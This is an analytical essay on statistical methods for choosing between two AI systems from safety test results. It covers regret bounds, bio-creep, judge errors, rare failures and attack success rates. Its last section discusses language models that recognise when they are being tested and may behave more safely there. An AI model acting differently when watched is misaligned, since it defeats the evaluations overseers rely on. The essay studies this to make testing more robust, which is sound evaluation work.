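In decision theory, the list of possible states should include the differences that are realistic, while the tolerance should reflect how large a difference has to be to matter. Setting ε equal to δ can then have the odd result that an organisation meets its tolerance without testing anything. Suppose it is sure that a small patch cannot change the failure rate by more than 0.1 points in either direction. Deciding by coin toss then has a maximum regret of 0.05 points, which is within the tolerance if δ is 0.05 points.

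A trial of two operations for unstable shoulders shows how investigators can consult patients. In *A multi-centre randomized controlled trial comparing electrothermal arthroscopic capsulorrhaphy*, researchers asked 15 patients for the smallest improvement they would consider significant on a 100-point quality-of-life scale. The answers ranged from 20 to 50 points, with a median of 30. The investigators agreed on 20 points without having seen these answers, and the trial used that number. Choosing 20 instead of 30 requires 2.25 times as many patients, but it accounts for those who would value an improvement smaller than 30 points.

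An AI developer could do something similar. For example, people who work with victims of fraud could speak for them when the developer sets H and h. Users whose harmless requests the safeguard might block should have a say in the weight on refusals. The developer knows best what each system costs to run.

It would be better to publish H than δ alone, because traffic can change. If the number of relevant requests doubles, 1,000 extra failures a month corresponds to half the former δ, and anyone can recalculate δ from H. If the organisation later learns that failures are more serious than it thought, it should change h before the next test and explain why.

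### Drift over repeated replacements

A tolerance for one decision does not limit the total loss from a series of decisions. If each replacement raises the expected failure rate by at most ε, the rate after k replacements can be up to kε higher than at the start.

This limit is attainable. Suppose the organisation tests one candidate a month with ε at 0.05 points, and each candidate is 0.22 points less safe than the system in service at the time. The organisation has a 23% chance of adopting each one by mistake, so the expected failure rate rises by 0.05 points a month. After a year it is 0.6 points higher, or 12,000 more failures a month, although every decision met the tolerance of 1,000 more failures a month.

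In practice some candidates are improvements. If candidates differ from the incumbent by the same amount in either direction, the failure rate rises on average only when the share of improvements is smaller than the test's error probability. With 500 cases per system and a gap of half a point, the error probability is about 38%. A team whose candidates were improvements only 30% of the time would thus gradually make its product less safe, even though it always deployed the system that did better in the test. (These are original calculations.)

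Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in software that manufacturers update after regulators approve it. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. For a filter, the equivalents are the share of unsafe requests it blocks and the share of harmless requests it lets through.

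In the simulations, an update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the manufacturer was only required to compare each update with the last approved version, both measures ended well below where they began.

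The remedy suggested earlier for non-inferiority tests, comparing every update with the original version, doesn't protect later improvements. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. Comparing only with the original did worst, because it let the manufacturer give up all the improvement since the first approval. Feng and colleagues controlled bio-creep by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. Putting both measures on a common scale would also help, because with equal weights each update in the first simulation would be a net loss of 1.25 points.

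*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods of controlling bio-creep work only if the data keep coming from the same distribution.

An organisation could also divide its tolerance among the replacements it expects to make. With 12 a year, each would get a twelfth of the total and need 144 times as many test cases. The organisation would need far fewer test cases if it kept the old versions and, at the end of the year, deployed whichever of the 13 versions had the fewest failures. This takes about 14 times as many cases per version as a single comparison, by Manski and Tetenov's general bounds (an original calculation). The organisation would have to make sure that developers didn't tune new versions to the test requests.

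### Judging risk relative to competitors

A similar drift can occur across an industry. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that 13 AI organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

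OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must conclude that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed a similar step on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small.

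Williams and colleagues point out that companies would need to establish what counts as a meaningful increase, which a published H would do. Without one, each company can call its own increase small while the total keeps growing. They compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. If six companies each accepted 1,000 more failures a month, the public would face 6,000 more.

A competitor's weak safeguards can justify lowering h for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains less from a failure. Williams and colleagues doubt that this always holds. Attackers may not know about the other model or may find it hard to switch, and two models together may help them more than either alone. The argument fails almost completely for accidents, such as harmful health advice, because someone who receives dangerous advice from one company's model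 is no better off if another company's model also gives it.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer stops it from becoming the least careful company, but does not limit how low the least careful company's safety standards can fall. An absolute standard would set that limit. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes such a standard in the first version of Anthropic's policy, which specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It substantially revised the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

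## Rare and severe harms

A tolerance stated in percentage points is not useful when failures are rare. If an organisation knows that neither system fails on more than 0.1% of requests, regret cannot exceed 0.1 points, so any rule for choosing between the systems meets a tolerance of 1 point, even with no data.

But 0.1% is 1,000 failures per million requests, which could be intolerable if each failure helps someone commit a serious crime. The organisation should therefore decide how much harm it would tolerate and convert that to a rate, as it did for δ. If it would accept an average of 10 avoidable failures per million requests, its tolerance is 0.001 percentage points. Choosing by coin toss has a maximum regret of 500 failures per million, which is 50 times that tolerance.

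### Ties at zero failures

Suppose A fails on 1,000 requests in a million and B on 500. The table shows what happens under the empirical success rule, with a coin toss after a tie. (The figures are original calculations using Poisson probabilities, which describe counts of rare events.)

| Cases per system | Chance that neither system fails | Chance of choosing A, the worse system | Regret (failures per million) |
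|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 48% | 238 |
| 500 | 47% | 41% | 205 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 36% | 178 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 29% | 144 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 18% | 91 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 10% | 48 |

With fewer than about 460 test cases per system, it is more likely than not that neither system fails. The organisation's choice is little better than a coin toss until the number of cases per system approaches one over the failure rate, which is 1,000 for A and 2,000 for B.

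When the expected number of failures is well below one, the probability of choosing the worse system is about

½ × (1 − nΔ).

The test improves on a coin toss only when one system fails and the other doesn't, and even then the system that fails is only slightly more likely to be the worse one. The normal approximation doesn't account for this. With 100 cases, it gives an error probability of 45% instead of the correct 48%, which more than doubles the apparent benefit of testing.

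With so many ties, the tie-breaking rule matters almost as much as the data. If the organisation kept A after every tie, its regret with 500 cases would rise from 205 to 338 failures per million if A were the worse system, and fall to 71 if B were. Any other evidence about the two systems is therefore useful for breaking ties.

### Too weak for a verdict, but useful for a choice

Kaur audited eight widely used safety test suites in July 2026. At the 5% level, their power to distinguish a system that fails on 1% of prompts from one that fails on 0.5% ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. A test would need about 3,679 prompts per system to reach 80% power.

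Kaur works for a security company, which may have an interest in how people regard public benchmarks, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The earlier formula for the detectable difference, solved for the number of prompts, gives

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,680.

The failure rates are assumptions, as Kaur acknowledges, and only the number of prompts varies between suites. The suites at the two ends of the range do not measure unsafe replies, since XSTest measures wrongful refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is therefore best read as describing tests of a given size.

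An organisation that has to choose can still learn a lot from tests of these sizes. With 520 prompts per system, the size of the AdvBench suite, the empirical success rule picks the better of Kaur's two systems 82% of the time. The table's power figures are Kaur's, and the rest are original calculations that treat the worse system as the incumbent.

| Suite | Prompts | Power of the 5% test | Better system chosen, empirical success | Regret, empirical success (points) | Regret, 5% rule (points) |
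|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 74% | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 79% | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 82% | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 97% | 0.01 | 0.20 |

With AdvBench, the organisation would have about 88 avoidable failures per 100,000 unsafe requests under the empirical success rule and about 387 under the 5% rule. Kaur is right that 520 prompts cannot reliably establish an improvement of this size. The organisation therefore has reason not to announce one, but it can still use the result to choose between the systems.

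This advantage shrinks as failures become rarer. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the organisation would choose wrongly about 41% of the time with the same 520 prompts.

### What a clean result shows

A system with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent cases without a failure. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n for the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a particular disaster.

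For 520 prompts with no failures, Kaur puts the limit at 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. That is informative if the organisation is worried about a failure rate of 1%, but not if it is worried about 0.1%. A system that fails on 0.1% of prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and the test would need nearly 3,000 prompts to reduce the chance of a perfect score to 5%.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If a rate of 0.1% is unacceptable and 0.05% is acceptable, 520 clean prompts are 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower. Someone who started with even odds should still give the unacceptable rate a 43% chance. If a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts, and the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the unacceptable rate once that rate is below about 14 in a million.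 Kaur argues that testers should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

If neither system fails in equally large tests, the results give no reason to prefer either one, however many prompts the tests contain. If one system's failure rate is known to be double the other's and both rates are low, one failure by A and none by B would double the odds that B is safer.

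A prompt that can cause a failure may also pass a few runs by chance. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared 5 and 150 runs of each prompt on two small models. Of the prompts that never failed in 5 runs, 16% failed at least once in 150 runs on Qwen 2.5 7B, and 3.8% did on Gemma 3n E4B. The overall failure rates hardly changed, at about 7.5% for Qwen and 0.6% for Gemma, so the extra runs matter little to an organisation comparing average rates. They matter more if attackers can repeat a request until it works.

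### A clean candidate against a known incumbent

The empirical success rule can go badly wrong when the incumbent has a long record and the candidate has a short, clean one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example involving contrast agents, which make medical scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors have given a new agent to 167 patients, and none has reacted.

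The observed rate of zero favours the new agent, while the upper limit of 1.8% is 12 times the old agent's rate and seems to favour the old one. Neither number is enough to choose between the agents. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

Always switching after this clean result has a maximum regret of about 17 reactions per 10,000 patients, compared with 15 for ignoring the trial and keeping the old agent. The minimax-regret rule, which uses no prior, is to switch with a probability of only about 0.47 after a clean result and never after a reaction. This lowers maximum regret to about 8. These are original calculations that allow any reaction rate for the new agent.

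A Bayesian can give a firmer answer, but it comes mostly from the prior. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior whose average is the old agent's rate. After the trial, their estimate for the new agent falls to about 2 reactions per 10,000, so they would switch. Someone who started by treating every reaction rate as equally likely would estimate 59 per 10,000 (an original calculation) and keep the old agent. Winkler and colleagues reject that prior as unrealistic because it gives a 50% chance that more than half of patients would react. They seem right, and the same objection applies to using such a prior for a new AI system that closely resembles its predecessor. But an organisation should say that its choice depends on its prior rather than its short test.

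### How severity raises the number of cases

Under Manski and Tetenov's general bound, the number of cases grows with the square of the ratio of the worst possible harm to the tolerance. If the worst outcome becomes 1,000 times as harmful and the organisation still accepts the same average harm, the bound becomes a million times as large. By the same scaling, the 145 cases needed for a tolerance of 1 point become about 145 million.

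Knowing that failures are rare greatly reduces this number. If both failure rates are at most 100 per million, about 47,000 cases per system reduce maximum regret to 10 per million. In general, if neither rate can exceed p, reducing maximum regret to p/10 takes about 4.7/p cases per system, which is 4.7 million when p is one in a million. (These are original calculations.) The organisation must also have grounds for believing that the rates are no higher than p. By the rule of three, showing that one system's rate is below 100 per million takes about 30,000 cases without a failure.

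Kaur also links severity to evidence by comparing the loss from deploying an unsafe model with the loss from an unnecessary delay. If the first is 100 times the second, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as not, a clean result must reduce the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%, with the acceptable rate again half the unacceptable one. Raising the ratio of losses from 100 to 10,000 would only double these numbers, because each clean prompt reduces the odds by the same factor. Testing for more severe harms becomes infeasible mainly because they are unacceptable at much lower rates.

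*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses this problem in aviation, where one requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

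Engineers can now simulate far more hours than they could then. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 follow-up, Littlewood and Strigini point out that this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the program that checks the results is reliable. An automated judge that fails to recognise one kind of dangerous reply would pass it every time, so even a billion cases with no reported failures would not reveal the mistake.

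### Evidence beyond failure counts

Testers can sometimes learn about a rare event by testing the steps that lead to it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses dangerous tasks that an AI agent must complete in stages, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each stage and record whether it completes it.

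Suppose a task has four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case is that it passes each stage about 9% of the time, so it would pass all four about 6 times in 100,000. Testing the whole task would take about 61,000 attempts, all failed, to give an equally low limit (an original calculation).

The risk from many attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. From the same test record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can bound the chance of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual stages if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress, the bound holds for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent cannot skip a stage and is never more likely to pass one in deployment than in the test, which the test does not check. Stage tests may also help in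 choosing between two systems, because one may pass early stages more often even if neither ever finishes the task.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's illustrative example, a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign would reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate is 0.1%. If the organisation knew that exactly one of the two systems was unsafe, and the campaign broke A but not B, the odds would be 81 to 1 that A was unsafe (an original calculation). To measure the 90% rate in practice, testers would have to run the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a rate.

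Another approach, called importance sampling, is to concentrate testing on inputs that are more likely to cause failures and then correct the estimated failure rate for the uneven sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used it on automatically generated mathematics problems and could distinguish models with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. The method works best when failures are concentrated in a small part of the input space that testers can find. For the rarest events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one version of the method often finds no input that triggers the behaviour and estimates the probability as zero. An organisation that got this result for both systems would again have a tie.

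*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small test sets to the scale of deployment. It estimates the probability that a model will produce a harmful output for each query, and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk across many more queries. The forecast could distinguish two systems that both passed every test case, if one was more likely to fail on some of them. But the forecast relies on the most dangerous queries following the same statistical pattern beyond the test set, and on future queries resembling past ones.

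Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining test results with other evidence, such as the system's structure and good engineering practice, supports stronger claims but often still falls several orders of magnitude short of what the most critical systems require. The remaining options are to deploy the system with limited confidence, to relax the requirement openly as a political decision about acceptable risk, or not to deploy it. A rule for picking the better of two AI systems leaves out the last option, which would mean deploying neither.

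## When test results do not carry over to deployment

Every guarantee so far assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the requests a system will receive in use, and that somebody scores each reply correctly. When either assumption fails, the resulting error does not shrink as the test grows. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which comes from observing a finite sample, from identification problems, which would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. An organisation can reduce an identification problem only by collecting different data or making an assumption.

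### Requests the test never samples

Suppose that a share κ of the requests in deployment are of a kind the test leaves out, such as requests in an untested language or attacks that nobody had invented when the test was written. A system's overall failure rate is then

(1 − κ) × its rate on the sampled kinds + κ × its rate on the unsampled kinds.

Regret divides in the same way. The test limits regret on the sampled kinds, as before. On the unsampled kinds the data reveal nothing, and in the worst state the chosen system always fails while the other never does. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Manski and Tetenov therefore show that

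maximum regret ≤ (1 − κ) × (usual bound) + κ.

This can guarantee a tolerance of ε only if κ, the unsampled share of requests, is no larger than ε. The sampled part must then meet a stricter tolerance of (ε − κ)/(1 − κ). If ε is 1 point and 0.5% of requests are unsampled, that tolerance is about 0.5 points, and the general bound requires about 7,300 cases per system instead of 1,840 (an original calculation). If more than 1% of requests are unsampled, no number of test cases can provide this guarantee.

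The bound is cautious because it adds two worst cases that rarely occur together. If the systems differ greatly on unsampled requests but hardly at all on sampled ones, the organisation will still choose the better system about half the time. Allowing for this, about 250 cases per system are enough for a tolerance of 1 point when 1% of requests are unsampled, compared with 145 when none are (an original calculation using the normal approximation).

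Even so, no rule can guarantee a maximum regret below κ/2. Suppose the two systems are equally safe on sampled requests, and a fair coin decides which one always fails on the rest and which one never does. The test data look the same either way, so any rule picks the worse system half the time, and its regret is κ when it does. No rule can therefore guarantee regret within a tolerance of 1 point once more than 2% of requests are unsampled.

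Stoye shows that a finite test already achieves this minimum, and that further cases of the same kind are then worthless. The table applies his formula to a test in which a coin assigns each case to one of the systems. (The case counts are original calculations.)

| Unsampled share of requests | Lowest possible maximum regret (points) | Total cases beyond which more do not help |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | about 15,400 |
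| 2% | 1 | about 3,800 |
| 5% | 2.5 | about 570 |
| 10% | 5 | about 130 |

If half of all requests are unsampled, one test case gives as good a guarantee as a million. Under minimax regret, an organisation that doesn't know the unsampled share should use the largest value it considers possible.

Below these case counts, the organisation can ignore the unsampled requests and deploy whichever system did better. Above them, the maximum regret of that rule rises steadily towards κ, twice the minimum. The rule does badly when B is slightly safer on the sampled requests and A is much safer on the others. A will sometimes do better on a small test by luck, but a very large test will almost always lead the organisation to deploy B.

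### Why the best choice can be a mixture

A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow it to a range, but even an unlimited sample would not narrow it to a single value. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give an extreme example from an American election poll of May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who did not respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

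The ranges for the two AI systems are much narrower. Suppose an enormous test shows that A fails on exactly 8% of sampled requests and B on exactly 6%, and that 5% of requests are unsampled. A's overall failure rate then lies between 7.6% and 12.6%, and B's between 5.7% and 10.7%. The organisation's regret could be as high as 12.6 − 5.7 = 6.9 percentage points if it deploys A, and 10.7 − 7.6 = 3.1 points if it deploys B.

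Under minimax regret, an organisation that must choose one system should choose B. If it can divide requests between them, Manski's formula gives B the share

(largest regret from A) / (largest regret from A + largest regret from B),

which is 69% here. Regret is then at most about 2.1 points, whichever system is better (these figures are original calculations). Unlike the split that Kitagawa and colleagues derive from risk aversion, this one minimises ordinary maximum regret, and it would remain after any amount of further testing on the same kinds of request. Manski compares it to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Choosing B at random with probability 69% would give the same expected regret, but it would leave all users with one system.

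The mixture depends on a very pessimistic state, in which B fails on every unsampled request and A on none. Many researchers go to the other extreme and assume that missing data are "missing at random", which here would mean that each system has the same failure rate on sampled and unsampled requests. B would then be the better choice by 2 points. Dominitz and Manski think such assumptions are rarely credible outside well-run randomised experiments, and they recommend intermediate assumptions that limit how much the unobserved cases can differ from the observed ones.

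Suppose the organisation assumes that each system's failure rate on unsampled requests is within 10 points of its rate on sampled ones. B's overall advantage then lies between 1.1 and 2.8 points, so the organisation should deploy B everywhere (an original calculation). The choice between a mixture and B alone depends on an assumption that the organisation cannot check with its existing test data. A small sample of requests of the kind the test missed would help more with that check than thousands more of the kind already sampled.

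### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers often report safety as an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtained the forbidden response. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together make a comparison of such rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which depends on the range of goals, the attacker's resources and the definition of success. The test must also measure those quantities accurately.

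Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two methods of attacking the language model Llama 2. The researchers who compared them reported success rates of 89% for the first and 31% for the second. But they had sampled 392 responses per prompt for the first method and selected the most promising one, while they had generated a single response for the second. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found that simply giving a smaller version of the model each prompt 50 times, at a setting that makes its answers highly varied, succeeded for 83% of prompts.

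The same mistake can distort a comparison of two systems. If testers try each request once on A and ten times on B, and both systems have a 1% chance of failing per try, A's attack success rate will be about 1% and B's about 10%.

Giving both systems the same number of tries removes that bias, but the organisation must still decide how many tries to allow. Suppose A always fails on 5% of requests and never on the others, while B has a 1% chance of failing on each try, whatever the request. With one try per request, B is safer because it fails on 1% of requests and A fails on 5%. With 100 tries, A still fails on 5% of requests, but B fails at least once on about 63% (original calculations). The organisation should allow about as many tries as its real attackers can make.

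The list of prompts can also undermine a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of 160 supposedly harmful prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of ten prompts about political activities would clearly break the policy it was meant to test. A system that answers more of these prompts may be more helpful rather than less safe.

Some organisations use one language model to question the system under test and another to score its replies. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in *When No Benchmark Exists*, using Norwegian scenarios that had no prepared correct answers. They varied the tested model, the questioner and the judge, and found that the tested model affected the scores most, but the other two also mattered a good deal. Changing the questioner altered both the scores and the differences between tested models.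 When they compared two models that a Norwegian public body might buy, which was safer depended on the type of scenario and on how they measured risk. An organisation should therefore test both systems with the same questioner and judge, and should not expect the ranking to hold for another questioner.

### Judges that err differently on the two systems

Using the same judge for both systems does not ensure a fair comparison. If the judge flags a share s of a system's real failures and a share f of its safe replies, the measured failure rate is on average

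s × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems, each of which attackers defeat 50% of the time. The judge scores 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the measured rates average 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The published figures imply that the judge flags 76% of the first system's failures and 16% of its safe replies, but 90% and 30% of the second's. Equal overall accuracy therefore does not show that a judge treats two systems alike.

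When failures are uncommon, false alarms are a greater danger than missed failures, because nearly all replies are safe. Suppose A really fails on 8% of requests and B on 6%, and the judge flags 90% of each system's failures. If it also flags 1% of A's safe replies and 4% of B's, the measured failure rates are 8.1% for A and 9.2% for B, which reverses the ranking. If B's false-alarm rate were 2.9% instead, the two systems would look equal.

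A larger test makes this worse. With 500 cases per system, the organisation would wrongly keep A about 72% of the time, for a regret of about 1.4 points. With 5,000 it would do so about 97% of the time, for a regret of about 1.9 points. With an accurate judge and 500 cases, regret would be about 0.2 points. In general, if errors in scoring can shift the measured lead by up to b points, the maximum regret of the empirical success rule can be as much as b points above the usual bound. (The figures and the bound are original calculations.)

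*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that a judge with the same error rates on both systems only shrinks the measured difference between them. In the paper's example, a judge scores a customer-support agent on whether it resolves each request. If the judge recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones, a real improvement of 2 points appears on average as 1.7 points. But if it recognises only 87% of the new version's good replies, the same improvement appears as a fall of 0.25 points.

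There are known reasons for such differences. Judges can favour text from their own model, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply, an error they rarely made with other models. The remedy is for people to check a sample of replies from each system, including replies the judge called safe. The organisation can then estimate s and f for each system separately and correct the measured rates:

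estimated true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

The corrected rates are only as precise as the human sample, so the organisation has to include the uncertainty in s and f when it calculates regret.

### Predicting live results from past launches

Even when scores are accurate, an improvement in an offline test may not produce an improvement for users. Schultzberg proposes estimating how offline results relate to live results from past product changes that the organisation tested both offline and live on users. Under the resulting rule, the organisation ships a new change, drops it, or sends it to a live test.

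The organisation supplies the measured offline and live effects of each past change, the standard errors of those measurements, the standard error of the new offline result, and how much risk of a wrong decision it will accept. The simplest version of the rule assumes that the true offline and live effects are jointly normal and that the new change comes from the same population as the past ones.

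Sampling error in the past results makes the relationship between offline and live effects look weaker than it is. It increases the variance of the measured effects but, if the offline and live errors are independent, does not change their covariance on average. Schultzberg therefore subtracts the known error variances. In his worked example, true offline effects explain 60% of the variance in true live effects, but the uncorrected estimate would be only 24%.

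In that example, the true offline effects of past changes average 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2. Their live effects average 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The new offline result has a standard error of 1 point, and the organisation accepts a 10% risk. The rule is then:

- Ship if the offline improvement is at least 2.94 points.
- Kill if the offline result is a fall of 3.02 points or more.
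- Run a live test if the result is in between.

About 14% of changes ship, 6% are dropped and 80% go to a live test. An offline improvement of 2 points predicts a live improvement of about 0.19 points, with a 19% chance that the true live effect is zero or negative (both figures are original calculations). A change with that result would need a live test. If no live test were possible, an organisation that wanted the best expected live result should ship it. Sending such a wide range of offline results to a live test makes sense only because the organisation can still learn more before it decides.

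Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 past changes, which were alternative headlines from the news site Upworthy rather than new versions of an AI system. The offline judge scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, while the live outcome was whether they clicked. The fitted threshold for shipping was an improvement of 134 points on a scale that allows at most 100, and every change would have gone to a live test. The result shows that nothing ships under this rule when the offline score is a poor predictor of the live outcome, but it is no evidence that safety tests of AI systems are equally poor predictors.

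An AI developer would find the rule hard to apply because it needs many comparable launches. The simulations set a target of 5% for the share of shipped changes that should not have shipped. The true share exceeded that target in 20% of sets of 100 past changes and in 6% of sets of 400. Mixing different kinds of change to enlarge the set can create a misleading correlation between offline and live effects. Schultzberg constructs an example with two groups of changes, where offline effects predict nothing within either group but explain 81% of the variance in live effects when the groups are combined.

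The rule also stops the organisation from learning whether large offline improvements still help users, because it ships those changes without a live test. The improvements could stop helping without anyone noticing. Schultzberg proposes auditing the rule by running live tests on a random share of the changes it would have shipped. For safety, a live test exposes users to the worse system and may be too small to detect rare failures, so the organisation may have to follow a random sample of real conversations for longer.

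### What agreement with reality guarantees

Developers often defend an offline test by reporting its correlation with real outcomes. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates how much an organisation could lose by relying on a test with a given correlation. The title refers to tornado forecasts from 1884 that were 96.6% correct, although a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Similarly, a test can correlate strongly with real outcomes because it identifies which tasks are hard, even if it cannot tell two systems apart.

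Viola's small example has three systems and three tasks. Two tests each have a correlation of about 0.954 with the real success rates, but using the first to pick a system for each task would lose an organisation 6.7 points on average, while using the second would lose it 20. A third test ranks the systems correctly on every task, yet the system with the highest average test score is actually the worst of the three, and deploying it loses 20 points. This can happen if the test exaggerates that system's advantage on a task where it really is better.

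The two failures have different causes. Choosing a system for each task requires ranking the systems correctly within that task, and a correlation across all tasks and systems may barely reflect those rankings. If one system will be used for every task, the choice requires correct averages across tasks. Viola proves that a statistic based only on the order within tasks cannot, from its value alone, guarantee a good choice in this case. A correlation can sometimes guarantee one if the real results are also available. For one robot simulator, a correlation of only 0.785, together with the published table of real results, rules out any loss from deploying the system with the highest average score.

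A choice between only two systems can be wrong even when the correlation is high. Suppose half of unsafe requests are plainly worded and half are jailbreaks (an original example).

| | A, real failure rate | B, real failure rate | A, test | B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 4% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Jailbreaks | 64% | 60% | 60% | 64% |

The correlation between test results and deployment results is 0.994, because jailbreaks succeed far more often than the other kind of request in both. But the test favours A on both kinds of request, although B is safer on both in deployment, so an organisation that followed the test would choose A and lose 3 points.

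Viola's guarantees are based on the worst possible test with a given correlation, and most tests will do better. None of the 51 correlations in the 11 robotics papers he examined guaranteed that someone choosing a system for each task would lose at most 5 points. The highest, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 points. He recommends publishing the full tables of test and real results. For an organisation choosing one of two systems, the most useful evidence is how closely past differences between systems in the test matched their differences in use.

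### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system responds to the same request in the same way in a test and in use. A language model may be able to tell the two situations apart, for example because a scenario is artificial or the wording is typical of a benchmark, and it may then behave more safely in the test. Recent models sometimes output statements that they may be in a test. These statements make the assumption less certain, although they do not show that a model behaves differently as a result.

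For the earlier bound, a request that the model recognises as a test counts as a different kind of request from the same one in deployment. If a system recognises every test case, the unsampled share of deployment is 100%, however closely the test wording matches real requests. The bound on maximum regret then rises to 100 points. No rule can guarantee regret below 50 points, and a coin toss guarantees 50 without any data.

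The organisation can recover the guarantee only by assuming a limit on how much recognition changes the measured gap between the systems. If both systems fail 3 points more often in use than in the test, the gap stays the same and the choice is unaffected. Recognition can affect the choice only if it changes one system's failure rate more than the other's. If it can shift the measured lead by up to b points, the maximum regret of the empirical success rule can be up to b points above the usual bound, as with errors by a judge.

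Suppose A fails on 8% of requests both in the test and in use, while B fails on 6% in the test and 9% in use. With 500 test cases per system, the organisation would deploy B about 89% of the time, and its expected regret would be about 0.9 percentage points. With 5,000 cases per system, it would almost always deploy B, and its expected regret would be about 1 point (original calculation).

This can strengthen the earlier case for favouring an incumbent with a record in use, because a more capable candidate may be better at recognising tests. The concern does not apply if B is a simple filter that cannot tell a test from real use. To reduce the problem, the organisation can build its test from real conversations, or give B a small random share of live traffic and check its replies before they reach users. It can then estimate b for B instead of assuming it.
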